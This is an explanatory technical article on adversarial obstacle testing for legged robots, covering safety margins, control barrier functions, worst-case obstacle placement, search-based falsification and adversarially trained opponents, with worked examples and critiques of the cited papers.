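# Adversarial testing of legged robots against moving obstacles, and what it shows about worst-case safety

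## What an adversarial obstacle trial tests

An adversarial obstacle trial tests a mobile robot's safety by deliberately placing or moving obstacles to make its task hard to do safely. The aim is to find failures in a laboratory before they happen in a warehouse or on a pavement. In *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) describe a trial in which a four-legged robot crosses a five-by-five-metre floor towards a goal near one corner, while two other robots move between the points of a one-metre grid to block its way. The four-legged robot must get within 0.3 m of the goal and stay at least 0.3 m from both blockers. At one point it cut a corner just as a blocker moved in, and briefly came too close.

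The *robot under test* is the quadruped, including its sensors, planner and walking controller. The two blockers are *adversarial obstacles*. The *test parameter*, written d, is everything the tester can set, which in this trial is the four floor coordinates of the blockers. The *feasible test space* is the set of values d may take. Akella and colleagues use a separate symbol for factors that affect a run but that nobody can model or set, such as friction and signal delays. Because of these factors, two runs with the same d can end differently, so one clean run does not show that the robot will always succeed at that d.

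The quadruped has a *reach-avoid task*, meaning it must reach a goal region while staying out of forbidden regions. A timed version adds a deadline. *Winning a Won Game* (2026), which concerns a quadruped jumping over a gap, notes that a plain reach-avoid rule stops applying once the robot enters the target, so a robot can satisfy it and then fall on landing. The rule in the blocking trial requires the robot to stay separated from the blockers at all times, even after it reaches the goal.

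### The layers behind a sidestep

Getting out of the way of something is a long chain of operations for a legged robot. MacLin, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds*, lay out the whole chain for a Spot, the quadruped made by Boston Dynamics, which they sent across a field of five wheeled robots. (Those robots moved about but did not try to get in the way.)

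Five depth cameras on the robot's body each return a cloud of points. Software merges the clouds, marks the cells of a floor map that contain something, groups the marked cells and fits a circle to each group. About 18 times a second, the planner gets a new list of circles, which gives their positions but doesn't predict where anything is heading. The robot also needs an estimate of its own position, which here comes from odometry, a running sum of its own movements. A route planner searches the map and sets intermediate goals. About 36 times a second, a local planner works out a path for the next second or less and sends the matching forward, sideways and turning velocities to the walking controller, which converts them into leg movements. MacLin and colleagues can't see how Spot's walking controller works, so they can only allow some slack for the difference between the path they plan and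 the path the body takes.

Many robots have a *safety filter* between the planner and the legs. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the filter receives the planner's command and passes on the nearest command that meets a safety condition. Far from danger, the filter changes nothing. MacLin and colleagues build the keep-out rule into the local planner instead of using a separate filter.

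When obstacles move, the planner's information about them goes out of date. In MacLin and colleagues' simulations, obstacles cross the robot's path at up to 1 m/s and their perceived positions refresh fifteen times a second, so this delay alone can put an obstacle nearly 7 cm from where the planner places it. The planner had no collisions in fifty runs among 25 stationary cylinders, but nine when the cylinders slid back and forth. On the real Spot, two of 22 crossings involved contact. The planner mathematically guarantees that its path is clear at every instant, not merely at sampled points, but only for obstacles as the robot perceived them when it computed the path. The guarantee doesn't cover later obstacle movement, camera errors or a body that strays beyond the slack, and MacLin and colleagues think these probably explain the two contacts. An adversarial obstacle can be moved to exploit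 these gaps in the guarantee.

How much of a robot's system a trial tests depends on the set-up. In a trial by So and colleagues, a small drone turned unpredictably towards a quadruped. A laboratory positioning system supplied both machines' positions, so the trial could not have revealed errors from the quadruped's own cameras.

### What legs add

A legged robot may fall when it brakes hard, whereas a wheeled one usually just stops. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) treats falling as the main unsafe event for legged robots. Its examples are all two-legged, and they show that the response can be irregular. One robot fell in three of ten attempts to go from 0.2 m/s to 0.8 m/s. Another survived a hundred trials of a 40 N push along its direction of travel combined with a 25 N push from the left, but fell in five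 of ten when the 25 N push came from the right. Four legs give a wider base, so these figures do not carry over to quadrupeds. They still suggest that an obstacle might make a legged robot fall without touching it, by forcing it to change speed.

A legged robot's feet swing out and land somewhere new at each step, so testers have to decide which contacts count as collision failures. In hardware tests of the quadruped ANYmal-D on steps, *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses lower-leg contact as the main outcome and reports foot scuffs separately, without counting them as collision failures. Another team could reasonably define failure differently and report a different rate for the same footage.

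Spot is longer than it is wide, so the floor area it covers changes as it turns. MacLin and colleagues simplify its outline to a disc of radius 0.6 m, which extends beyond the body by about 5 cm at the front and back and 35 cm at each side. They also cap its speed at 1.2 m/s forwards and 0.6 m/s sideways. The direction a blocker comes from therefore affects both how much clearance the robot really has and how fast it can move out of the way.

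### Safety margin, violation and contact

To say how close a run came to failure, testers use a *safety margin*, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and negative once it has broken the rule. For obstacles the usual choice is

h = distance − clearance.

The value h is the distance to the obstacle minus the required clearance. If the required clearance is 0.3 m, an obstacle 1.2 m away gives h = 0.9 m, and one 0.25 m away gives h = −0.05 m. With several obstacles, h is the smallest of their values.

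A *violation* is any moment at which h is negative, and *contact* is physical touching. Either can occur without the other. An obstacle whose edge is 0.55 m from the centre of Spot, directly to one side, has intruded 5 cm into the robot's disc but is still about 30 cm from its flank. Aviation has long used a similar distance-based criterion. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Conversely, if the clearance does not allow for the legs, a foot can strike an obstacle while h stays positive.

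Distance also misses falls. A quadruped can topple two metres from the nearest blocker while a distance-based h stays well within the safe range. Researchers concerned with falls therefore include them in the margin. *Winning a Won Game* defines the margin as the smallest of three scaled quantities: the trunk's height above the ground, the body's tilt and the force on any part other than the feet. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) counts a simulated run as a failure when any corner of the torso comes within 0.10 m of the ground. Readers should check how h is defined whenever a paper reports "no violations".

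A *control barrier function* is a safety margin with an extra property: whatever state the robot is in, some command that it can carry out will keep the margin from falling below zero. Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems based on Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition for robots whose motion obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command. In slightly condensed notation, every state x must satisfy

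max over u in U of ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here U is the set of commands that the motors allow, ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast the margin may shrink. Suppose α(h) = 2h, with h in metres and rates in metres per second. The margin may then shrink at 1 m/s at most when h = 0.5, at 0.2 m/s at most when h = 0.1, and not at all when h = 0. A safety filter can enforce the limit by rejecting any command that would break it.

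Whether distance minus clearance has this property depends on the obstacle. If the obstacle is stationary, a robot that can stop instantly always has a safe command, which is to stand still. (This is an idealisation, since a walking robot can't quite stop instantly.) If the obstacle advances at 1 m/s and the robot can back away at only 0.6 m/s, the reverse limit that MacLin and colleagues set for their Spot, the margin h shrinks at 0.4 m/s even when the robot backs straight away at full speed. With α(h) = 2h, backing away then fails the inequality once h drops below 0.2 m, so the same formula for h no longer guarantees an escape.

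### What a failure proves and what a pass does not

The claim "This robot always keeps its distance" covers every run in every permitted situation. One recorded violation refutes it, but even a thousand clean runs don't prove it, because the next arrangement of obstacles may cause a violation, or the same arrangement may turn out differently. In tests by Weng and colleagues, one robot under a repeated push of fixed strength stayed up for at least a hundred trials when walking backwards at 0.2 m/s, when stepping in place and when walking forwards at 0.4 m/s. But it fell in two trials out of five when walking forwards at 0.2 m/s, which is between two of the speeds that had looked safe.

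An adversarial obstacle trial is a form of *falsification*, the search for one case in which the robot fails. It is not *verification*, which means showing that the robot is safe in every case of a stated set. Runs without a failure may still raise confidence, as Corso and colleagues acknowledge for black-box testing in general, but covering every case could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs.

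The asymmetry applies more cleanly to the "avoid" half of the task than to the "reach" half. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, under which some bad event never happens, from liveness properties, under which some good event eventually does. A single run can refute a safety property, but it can't refute a liveness property unless there is a deadline, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive. The blocking trial's formal specification set no deadline, so strictly speaking the quadruped could have failed it only by breaching the required separation.

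Verification can offer a proof of safety, but it needs a mathematical model of the robot, and the proof is only as good as that model. Weng and colleagues argue that with an accurate model one could design a provably safe robot and skip the testing, and that without one the proof cannot be trusted. That seems too stark, since a rough model with valid error bounds can still support a proof. Such bounds are hard to establish for legged robots, whose responses change abruptly, as the pushing examples show, and this is a large part of why people test them.

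### Worst among which moves?

"Worst case" is meaningful only once the allowed obstacle moves are specified. Without limits, the hardest test is trivial, as when Akella and colleagues' 2023 method put the obstacle on top of the goal in a grid-world example. Even without an adversary, a layout may make a collision unavoidable. Every planner MacLin and colleagues tried collided in five of their fifty moving layouts, which may reflect the layouts more than the planners.

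The same holds for pushes. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* reports that a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped using the paper's learned safety filter stayed safe in all fifty trials against an adversary that could apply up to 50 N anywhere on the torso. *Winning a Won Game* also uses a Go2 but caps the force at 30 N, so the two adversaries search for the worst push in different sets of pushes. The kind of limit matters as well as its size. So and colleagues compare a cap on the disturbance at each instant, which lets an adversary push at the cap indefinitely, with a cap on total effort, which permits a short, violent shove. In their example, the shoves exceeded the instantaneous caps that two of the filters assumed, and those filters allowed collisions.

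The *local worst case* is the obstacle position that is hardest for the robot at the current moment, while the *global worst case* is the sequence of obstacle moves that does the most harm over a whole run. Akella and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their method finds the local worst case and may miss the global one.

### From simulated aircraft to walking robots

Engineers developed methods of searching for failures in simulation, mostly for cars and aircraft, where real tests are dangerous and failures in mature systems are rare. Because most random trials find no failure, they scored each run by a quantity such as the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles came, and used an optimiser to find disturbances that lowered it. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, tree search and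 reinforcement learning among the optimisers. It also describes adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure under a probability model rather than just any failure.

Most of these methods need a simulator of the vehicle together with its control software, and they usually return one fixed setting that makes that software fail. In 2020 Akella and colleagues proposed a *controller-agnostic test*, designed from a model of the robot's motion without knowledge of its control software. They estimated barrier functions from twenty simulated runs in which a small wheeled robot reached its goal safely, then used these functions to choose obstacle positions that would allow the robot as little progress as possible. The robots crashed in seven of twenty simulated tests. The 2023 paper added proofs that a hardest position always exists under stated assumptions, and applied the method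 to the quadruped.

They argue that what is hard for a robot's body to do should not depend on who programmed it. This suits an outside examiner, who may never see the code. Iowa State University's profile *Bowen Weng* describes the scenario-sampling paper's first author as both a developer who builds safe robots and a third party who checks developers' claims. He also chairs a subcommittee on legged robots at the standards body ASTM International. Because the test ignores the controller, it may never present the obstacle that would expose a fault peculiar to one program, such as a planner that hesitates between two gaps.

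## Choosing the obstacle position that leaves the robot least progress

A tester who can't see a robot's software can still work out what the best possible software could do, and Akella and colleagues base their 2023 method on this. For each possible obstacle position, they calculate how fast the robot could approach its goal with the best available command, without breaking the safety rule. They then place the obstacle where that rate is lowest.

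### The placement rule

Besides the safety margin h, the method uses a second function, written h_goal here, which is positive inside the goal region and negative outside it. In the quadruped trial it is

h_goal = 0.3 − distance to the centre of the goal,

in metres, so its rate of change, ḣ_goal, is the speed at which the robot closes in on the goal. The tester also needs a model of how the robot's body moves and a list of the commands that it can carry out.

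Suppose that the robot is in state x and the tester is considering obstacle positions d. The tester begins by collecting the commands that satisfy the control barrier condition for every obstacle:

U(x, d) = all allowed u with ḣ(x, d, u) ≥ −α(h(x, d)) for each obstacle.

A robot that starts safe and keeps to these commands stays safe, as long as the obstacles don't move. Next comes the best rate of progress that any of these commands gives:

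M(x, d) = max over u in U(x, d) of ḣ_goal(x, u).

Akella and colleagues call M a difficulty measure, although it runs backwards, since a small M means a hard test. The tester then chooses

d* = argmin over d in D of M(x, d),

where D is the feasible test space and "argmin" means the d at which M is smallest. As the robot moves, x changes and so does the answer, which is how the obstacles come to react to the robot during a run.

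In the paper, "maximally difficult" tests are those that minimise M, a single score calculated from one model of the body and one list of permitted positions. M is also calculated as if each obstacle stood still in its new position, and it identifies only the local worst case.

### When no safe command remains

For some positions U(x, d) is empty, so there is no rate of progress for M to measure. Akella and colleagues give these positions a fallback value m so that they rank as the hardest. This can be any number no higher than the lowest rate of progress possible anywhere in the model. In the quadruped model the robot can retreat from the goal at 7.07 m/s at most, so m = −10 would do. A position that leaves the robot some safe command cannot score below m, so the minimisation selects a position with no safe command whenever there is one.

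The paper's simulated wheeled robot drives at up to 0.2 units per second in a square two units wide. It must keep 0.175 units from a single obstacle, which the tester may put anywhere in the square. Over 1,000 runs from random starting states, the program always found an obstacle position with the fallback value, which was −5 in this example. In all eight tests the paper illustrates, the obstacle sits on top of the robot.

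This example uses squared distances, so h = distance² − 0.175², and an obstacle centred on the robot gives h = −0.031. With the paper's choice of α(h) = 10h, the barrier condition requires h to grow at a rate of at least 0.31. But squared distance has zero slope at the centre, so no command changes h at that instant. No command can therefore meet the condition, and U(x, d) is empty from the start.

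If U(x, d) is empty, no command can keep the margin's decline within the limit that α sets, but a violation need not follow when the robot starts at a safe distance. In 2020 Akella and colleagues showed that if the tester can find obstacle positions that leave U(x, d) empty at every moment, the margin will fall below any positive value, however small. They did not show that it falls below zero, so they say that the method "attempts" to force a violation.

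### Why a hardest position exists

With infinitely many choices, there may be no smallest value, just as there is no smallest positive number. If M had no minimum, the tester could always find a slightly harder position, so no position would be the hardest. The 2023 paper therefore sets out to prove that a minimum exists.

The proof is short in discrete time, where the robot acts in separate steps. Akella and colleagues assume finitely many commands and obstacle positions. For each position, M is then either m or the largest of finitely many numbers. Since there are finitely many positions, at least one of them gives the smallest M.

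The continuous-time proof takes more work. It assumes that the state space and the feasible test space are compact (for sets like these, bounded and including their own edges), that the allowed commands form a compact region with flat sides, such as a square of velocities, and that h and h_goal have continuous first derivatives. If some position leaves no safe command, it scores m, the lowest possible score, so it is a solution. If every position leaves a safe command, finding M is a linear programme, because the progress rate and the barrier limits both depend linearly on u. The proof then replaces the barrier limits with penalties for breaking them, known as Lagrange multipliers, and caps the penalties. This leaves a continuous function on compact sets, and a 1953 minimax theorem by Ky Fan gives the solution.

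The cap on the penalties looks like a weak point, because Akella and colleagues infer it from the penalties being finite for each d. That doesn't follow, since 1/d is finite for every positive d but has no upper limit. A small problem of the same form shows what can go wrong. Let u lie between −1 and 1 and d between 0 and 1, let the safety limit be d·u ≤ 0, and let progress be u + d. At d = 0 the limit has no effect and the best progress is 1. At any positive d the robot must keep u at or below zero, so the best progress is d. The tester can bring this as close to zero as desired but can never reach it. The proof would work if every position left a command that met all the barrier limits with room to spare.

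The gap matters little in practice. The example is contrived, and in the quadruped trial the tester chooses from a short list of positions, so a minimum always exists. But the continuous-time guarantee needs one more condition than the paper states.

Akella and colleagues extend the same argument, under a suitable continuity assumption, to tests that change the robot instead of its surroundings, for example by simulating a motor failure or adding friction.

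### An obstacle on the goal

The discrete version has its own degenerate answer. In the paper's example, a robot moves on a 10 by 10 grid. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay put, and the tester places one obstacle in any cell. Each cell has a score. The goal scores about 10, the obstacle about −10, and every other cell the average score of the cells its five moves lead to. Scores therefore rise towards the goal and fall towards the obstacle. A move is safe if it doesn't end on the obstacle, and its progress is the rise in score.

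Akella and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with random starting cells and goals, and they report that the program found a minimising position each time. In the three cases they plot, that position is the goal itself. This is because the scoring equations contradict each other when the obstacle and the goal share a cell, and the paper then sets every score to zero. No move can then raise the robot's score, so M is zero, which is the lowest it can be while the robot can safely stay where it is. If the obstacle is anywhere else, some neighbouring cell usually has a higher score.

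These 1,000 trials test whether an optimiser finds the minimum of a function. They do not measure how often robots fail, because no controller had to steer a robot past the obstacle.

Blocking the goal can test whether a robot waits at a safe distance, as it should, instead of pushing in, but not how well it finds a way round. In *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, Badithela and Murray (2021) avoid impossible tests by design. They also work with grids, but they block moves between cells before the run begins, so that every remaining route to the goal passes through certain waypoints in a certain order. Among the layouts that achieve this, they look for one that leaves as many separate routes open as possible.

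Badithela and Murray want to see the robot perform a particular manoeuvre. Their example is the parking test in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for self-driving cars, where barriers and parked cars forced each entrant to reverse and pull in repeatedly. But a fixed layout can't always force the manoeuvre. In one case they describe, the robot can go straight from the first waypoint to the goal, and they conclude that such cases need a test that reacts to the robot.

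### Restricting the obstacle to the corners of a cell

Akella and colleagues deal with the degenerate answers by limiting where the tester can put the obstacle. They replace D with a set that can change with the robot's state and with time, and they apply the existence proofs to each such set. The "hardest" position is then the hardest one permitted at that moment. Their 2020 simulations used a simpler restriction, keeping the obstacle at least 0.175 from the robot's current position. The tester therefore can't put the obstacle on top of the robot, but can still put it on top of the goal.

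In the quadruped trial, each blocker goes to a corner of the one-metre grid cell that the robot is in. The formula that the paper prints for the permitted positions is

{⌊x₁⌋, ⌊x₂⌋} × {⌈x₁⌉, ⌈x₂⌉},

where x₁ and x₂ are the robot's coordinates, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The paper tries it out on a robot at (0.3, 1.7) and gets (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are indeed the corners of the robot's cell. This is a coincidence of the numbers. For a robot at (2.5, 1.5), the formula gives (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 3), and only (2, 2) is a corner of the right cell. Akella (2023), in *Reliable Controller Synthesis*, his doctoral thesis at Caltech, prints the same formula with the same example. Since both texts describe blockers that move between grid points as the robot moves between cells, the intended set is almost certainly

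{⌊x₁⌋, ⌈x₁⌉} × {⌊x₂⌋, ⌈x₂⌉}.

Under this reading, the restriction keeps the task possible. The goal, at (3.5, 2.5), is in the middle of a cell, 0.707 m from each corner. The goal region's radius and the required clearance add up to 0.6 m, so a blocker at a corner leaves the whole goal region free. Two blockers at neighbouring corners are a metre apart and leave a corridor 0.4 m wide for the robot's centre.

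The restriction doesn't protect the robot in the same way. When the robot is within 0.3 m of a corner, as it is in 28% of each cell's area, the tester may assign a blocker to a point inside the required clearance. For example, if α(h) = h and the robot is at (2.85, 1.85), the rule sends a blocker to (3, 2), only 0.21 m away, because the robot would then have to back off. An exclusion zone like the one in the 2020 simulations, but enlarged to 0.3 m, would have prevented such placements.

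### A worked example

The hardware trial uses a very simple model in which the robot's velocity equals its command, ẋ = u, and each of the two velocity components can range from −5 to 5 m/s. When the robot is at (2.5, 1.5), the middle of its cell, the goal is 1 m to the right and 1 m up, so the robot approaches it at (u₁ + u₂)/√2. Without obstacles, the fastest approach is 10/√2, or 7.07 m/s, with both components at 5 m/s.

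Now put one blocker at the corner (3, 2), which is directly between the robot and the goal. Its distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707 m, so the margin is h = 0.707 − 0.3 = 0.407 m. Every bit of progress towards the goal reduces this margin by the same amount, so ḣ = −(u₁ + u₂)/√2. Akella and colleagues don't state which α they used in the hardware trial. Suppose that α(h) = h, which is a barrier gain of 1 per second. The barrier condition then reads

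(u₁ + u₂)/√2 ≤ 0.407,

and the best safe progress drops from 7.07 to 0.407 m/s. The other corners are just as far away, but they don't get in the way:

| Blocker at | Where it is, facing the goal | Change in margin at full speed towards the goal | Best safe progress, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | straight ahead | −7.07 m/s | 0.407 m/s |
| (3, 1) | to the right | 0 | 7.07 m/s |
| (2, 2) | to the left | 0 | 7.07 m/s |
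| (2, 1) | behind | +7.07 m/s | 7.07 m/s |

So the rule puts one blocker at (3, 2), which is also the common-sense choice. But the trial has two blockers, and the rule does not yet determine where the second one goes, because M remains at 0.407 m/s whichever other corner it occupies.

At other points, it takes both blockers to reduce M. With the robot moved up to (2.5, 2.5), the goal is exactly 1 m to its right and unobstructed progress is 5 m/s. A single blocker at (3, 3) has no effect on M, because the robot can veer downwards while still moving right at 5 m/s. The same is true of a single blocker at (3, 2), with the robot veering upwards. With blockers at both corners, the barrier conditions are u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.576 and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 0.576. Adding them gives u₁ ≤ 0.576, so M falls from 5 to 0.576 m/s. A tester who placed the blockers one at a time could miss this pair, which is a good reason to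 treat all the coordinates as a single d. The robot can still pass between the blockers, because a path through the middle stays 0.5 m from each, which is 0.2 m more than the rule requires.

These results depend heavily on the barrier gain. For the robot at (2.5, 1.5), the best safe progress with a blocker straight ahead is 0.407 times the gain, up to the limit of 7.07 m/s. A gain of 10, as in the wheeled-robot example, gives 4.07 m/s. Above about 17.4, the blocker makes no difference and all four corners tie. Akella and colleagues used a gain of 100 in their 2020 simulations, arguing that a large gain requires fewer assumptions about how the robot behaves near the edge of the safe region. The argument is sound, since a high gain allows for a robot that rushes up to an obstacle and stops at the last moment. But a high gain also means that most obstacles make no difference under the rule.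 In the quadruped model with a gain of 100, a blocker straight ahead would limit progress only once the margin fell to 7 cm.

The assumed top speed has a similar effect. Few walking robots can move at 5 m/s in two directions at once, and MacLin and colleagues limited their Spot to 1.2 m/s forwards. If the model allowed only 0.5 m/s in each direction, unobstructed progress would be 0.707 m/s. A blocker at (3, 2) would still cut this to 0.407 m/s at a gain of 1, but would no longer reduce it once the gain reached about 1.7. Reproducing the trial therefore requires the gain and the speed limit as well as the formula.

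### Looking several steps ahead

In the discrete version, the tester can also plan N steps ahead by considering every sequence of N commands and using the model to predict where each would leave the robot. Akella and colleagues define progress as the change in h_goal between the current step and step N, and they choose the obstacle position for which the best safe sequence makes the least progress. The existence proof still applies because N moves can be treated as one large move and the number of possible sequences is still finite.

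That number grows quickly with the number of steps, though. The five moves in the grid example give 25 sequences of two steps but nearly ten million of ten steps, and a straightforward search has to go through them all for each obstacle position. This version also predicts only the robot's future moves and keeps the obstacle in one place throughout the sequence.

The paper's definition of a safe sequence is flawed because it checks the safety margin only at step N. Suppose the robot is in cell (3, 5), the obstacle is in (4, 5), and N is 2. The sequence "right, right" ends in (5, 5), which is free, so it counts as safe even though the robot has passed through the obstacle. The method will then count progress that no safe robot could make, and some obstacle positions will look easier than they are. Checking the margin at every step would fix this without affecting the existence proof. The 2020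 simulations, which used a two-step lookahead, did impose the barrier condition at both steps. The quadruped trial used the continuous-time rule without lookahead, so the flaw doesn't affect its results.

### One benchmark for every controller

Because the rule ignores the controller, an examiner can calculate the hardest permitted positions in advance, as Akella and colleagues did for the hardware trial. The examiner can then use the same table of positions to test any controller that runs on the same body, including later versions of the current one. A test tailored to one controller is harder to reuse. A layout that defeats one planner may be harmless to another, so testing each planner only on its own hardest layout doesn't show which is safer.

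Two controllers tested under the same rule will meet the blockers in different places if one takes a wide detour and the other cuts corners, because the blockers respond to where the robot is. Counting violations alone could therefore mislead, since one robot may have faced harder situations than the other. M can be used to correct for this because it gives the best safe progress at every moment. If the best is 0.407 m/s with a blocker dead ahead, a robot that approaches at 0.3 m/s is within the limit without being overly slow, while one that approaches at 2 m/s is using up its margin faster than the barrier condition allows. Akella and colleagues don't make this comparison, and for the hardware trial they plot only the safety margin over time.

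It is less clear whether a low M goes with a high risk of failure. *Evaluating Dynamic Environment Difficulty for Obstacle Avoidance Benchmarking* (2024) starts from the premise that a harder map should consistently lower the success rate of obstacle avoidance. The researchers ran many tests with different motion planners and gaze planners (which decide where the robot looks) and chose the metric that best matched this premise. Their metric grades a whole map of moving obstacles, whereas M grades one arrangement at one instant. They also have to run controllers to find out what is difficult, which M is designed to avoid. But their approach ties difficulty to actual failures, including those of robots that looked the wrong way, while M assumes that the robot knows exactly where everything is.

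The best evidence that low-M placements cause the robot trouble comes from the 2020 simulations. Akella and colleagues gave each run two scores between 0 and 1, one for the robot's average distance from its goal and one for how close it stayed to the obstacle. In the twenty ordinary runs used to estimate the barrier functions, the first score was just under 0.4 and the second was around 0.7. In the twenty test runs, every score was higher, with the first above 0.4 and the second above 0.8. The tests were clearly harder than the ordinary runs, but the ordinary runs were all successful by design. A fairer comparison would have included an obstacle that moved at random or drove straight at the robot, since either might also have raised the scores. Neither the 2020 nor the 2023 paper reports testing several controllers on the same placements to see whether failures become more common as M falls.

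## Searching for obstacle behaviour that defeats a particular controller

Akella and colleagues' placement rule doesn't depend on the software that steers the robot. A tester who can run that software, even without reading its code, can instead let it steer a simulated robot past an obstacle, see how close the robot comes, change the obstacle's behaviour and try again. If the search succeeds, it finds an obstacle path that defeats this particular controller.

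### The search loop

The tester first decides what may vary. For a moving obstacle, d could be three numbers: when the obstacle sets off, how fast it goes and where it crosses the robot's route. The tester proposes a value of d, simulates a whole run with the real controller in charge, and scores the run by its lowest safety margin:

score(d) = min over t of h(t, d).

A negative score means the tester has found a violation. Otherwise, the tester uses the scores so far to propose a new d and repeats the loop until a run fails or the computing time runs out.

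Because the score covers the whole run, the search can find an obstacle path that looks harmless at first but traps the robot ten seconds later. The measure M can't identify such a path because it covers only a single instant. However, computing each score requires a full simulation.

Scores like this can be hard to minimise. Corso and colleagues note that they may not change smoothly. For example, if an obstacle leaves a moment later, the robot may pass on its other side. When the margin combines several quantities, such as distance and body tilt, the choice of units can determine which one the search reduces. Testers can rescale the quantities, but only if they know the likely ranges in advance. Some also penalise improbable disturbances so that the search doesn't return one that would never happen.

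### Ways to choose the next attempt

The simplest method is to propose obstacle paths at random and ignore the earlier scores, which is wasteful when failures are rare.

An evolutionary search keeps the proposals that scored worst for the robot and alters them slightly. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, used one to test ANYmal, an inspection quadruped made by ANYbotics. The search started from five simple layouts of boxes, cylinders and walls on a 10 m route. Between runs, it moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to reduce the robot's smallest distance from them. The obstacles stayed still during each run.

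The search produced 429 tests for an experimental navigation program. The robot reached its goal safely in 40.3% of them, and in another 42.2% its collision-protection layer halted it. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the search selects for hard layouts. A newer program succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, but that comparison favours it, because the search had targeted the older program. When Khatiri and colleagues repeated the search against the newer program, it succeeded in 68.3% of 422 tests, so it was still much better than the older one.

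They take the drop from 71.2% to 68.3% as a sign that the search finds each program's own weaknesses. With about 420 tests in each set, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. In the separate layouts, the newer program's success rate fell from 98.3% to 76.3% among the cylinders but rose from 69.2% to 89.8% with two offset boxes.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a *policy*, which picks the obstacle's next move from the current situation. The obstacle can then react to the robot during the run. Evidence from driving software casts doubt on whether this improves on random search. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study in which reinforcement learning had beaten random search at making a simulated car fail, and found that the study had counted collisions differently for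 the two methods. With the same counting, four-hour searches on a straight road found an average of 6.15 violations with reinforcement learning and 6.20 with random search. The results were just as close on two other routes. The learning method treated each new combination of 19 measurements as a new situation, so it rarely met the same one twice and had little to learn from.

A version with a neural network did better, finding about twice as many collisions as random search on two routes, but it found fewer than random search on the third. It was rewarded for bringing another car close to the car under test, and on the third route it did this without causing collisions. The same could happen with a legged robot. If the robot copes well at close quarters, an obstacle that stays near it will earn a high reward without revealing any failures.

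### Training an obstacle as an opponent

In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) trained a robot and a moving obstacle together. In their method, Hi-QARL, a simulated Unitree Go1 quadruped crosses a room towards a target while a box slides sideways in front of it. One neural network chooses the robot's walking velocity and another turns this into joint movements. A third network sets the speed of the box and is rewarded when the box gets close to the robot. The method is meant to train a robot to handle moving obstacles better, but it also produces an obstacle tailored to that robot.

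A perfect opponent can spoil this kind of training, because if the box blocks every attempt from the start, the robot has no successes to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023), on which Hi-QARL builds, also describes a mathematical difficulty. Training has to find a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each side's best reply can change abruptly when the other side changes a little, so training may never settle, or it may settle on a poor strategy.

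Both papers get round this by making the opponent imperfect. They borrow the *quantal response* model, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1995. A player in this model usually picks good moves but sometimes picks bad ones, with

probability of a move ∝ exp(value of the move / α).

The number α is called the temperature. Suppose the box can choose between a move that earns it 2 points and one that earns it 1. It picks the better move 52% of the time at α = 10, 73% of the time at α = 1, and almost always at α = 0.1. Hi-QARL starts with a high temperature and lowers it in small steps, but only while the robot performs above a set threshold.

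Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues compared four training methods in rooms that contained a well-trained adversarial box and two randomly placed stationary obstacles. Robots trained with a stationary box, or with one that moved at random, scored zero. Robots trained against an adversarial box without the gradual temperature schedule scored 0.13, and those trained with Hi-QARL scored 0.39. The paper prints these scores as percentages, which would mean fewer than one success in 200 runs even for the best method. They are more likely proportions (13% and 39%), but on either reading the robot failed most of the time.

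All of this took place in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with no hardware trials. At a low temperature, the box nearly always takes the move that its network scores highest, but those scores may be wrong, so the box isn't necessarily a worst-case opponent.

### Small disturbances that topple a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had applied this kind of search to a real quadruped a year earlier, though without obstacles. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, they used reinforcement learning to attack the part of the software that keeps an ANYmal robot upright. Their main target was a walking controller that had performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves.

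The trained attacker could give velocity commands of up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and turning commands of up to 0.5 rad/s, and could add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own orientation. In simulation it could also push on the feet with up to 15 N along each axis. None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 s, and Shi and colleagues trained the attacker to vary them smoothly, because real sensor errors don't flip back and forth at full strength.

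Any two kinds of disturbance together could make the simulated robot fall, but no single kind could. On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only the commands and the orientation errors, because they couldn't reproduce the pushes accurately. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, and an early stop protected the hardware. With the errors scaled down to 2°, it stayed up in both. An ANYmal's own orientation estimate can be almost 3° out on a flat indoor floor, so the size of the errors is realistic. Their timing is less realistic, because natural errors don't occur in a sequence chosen to make the robot fall.

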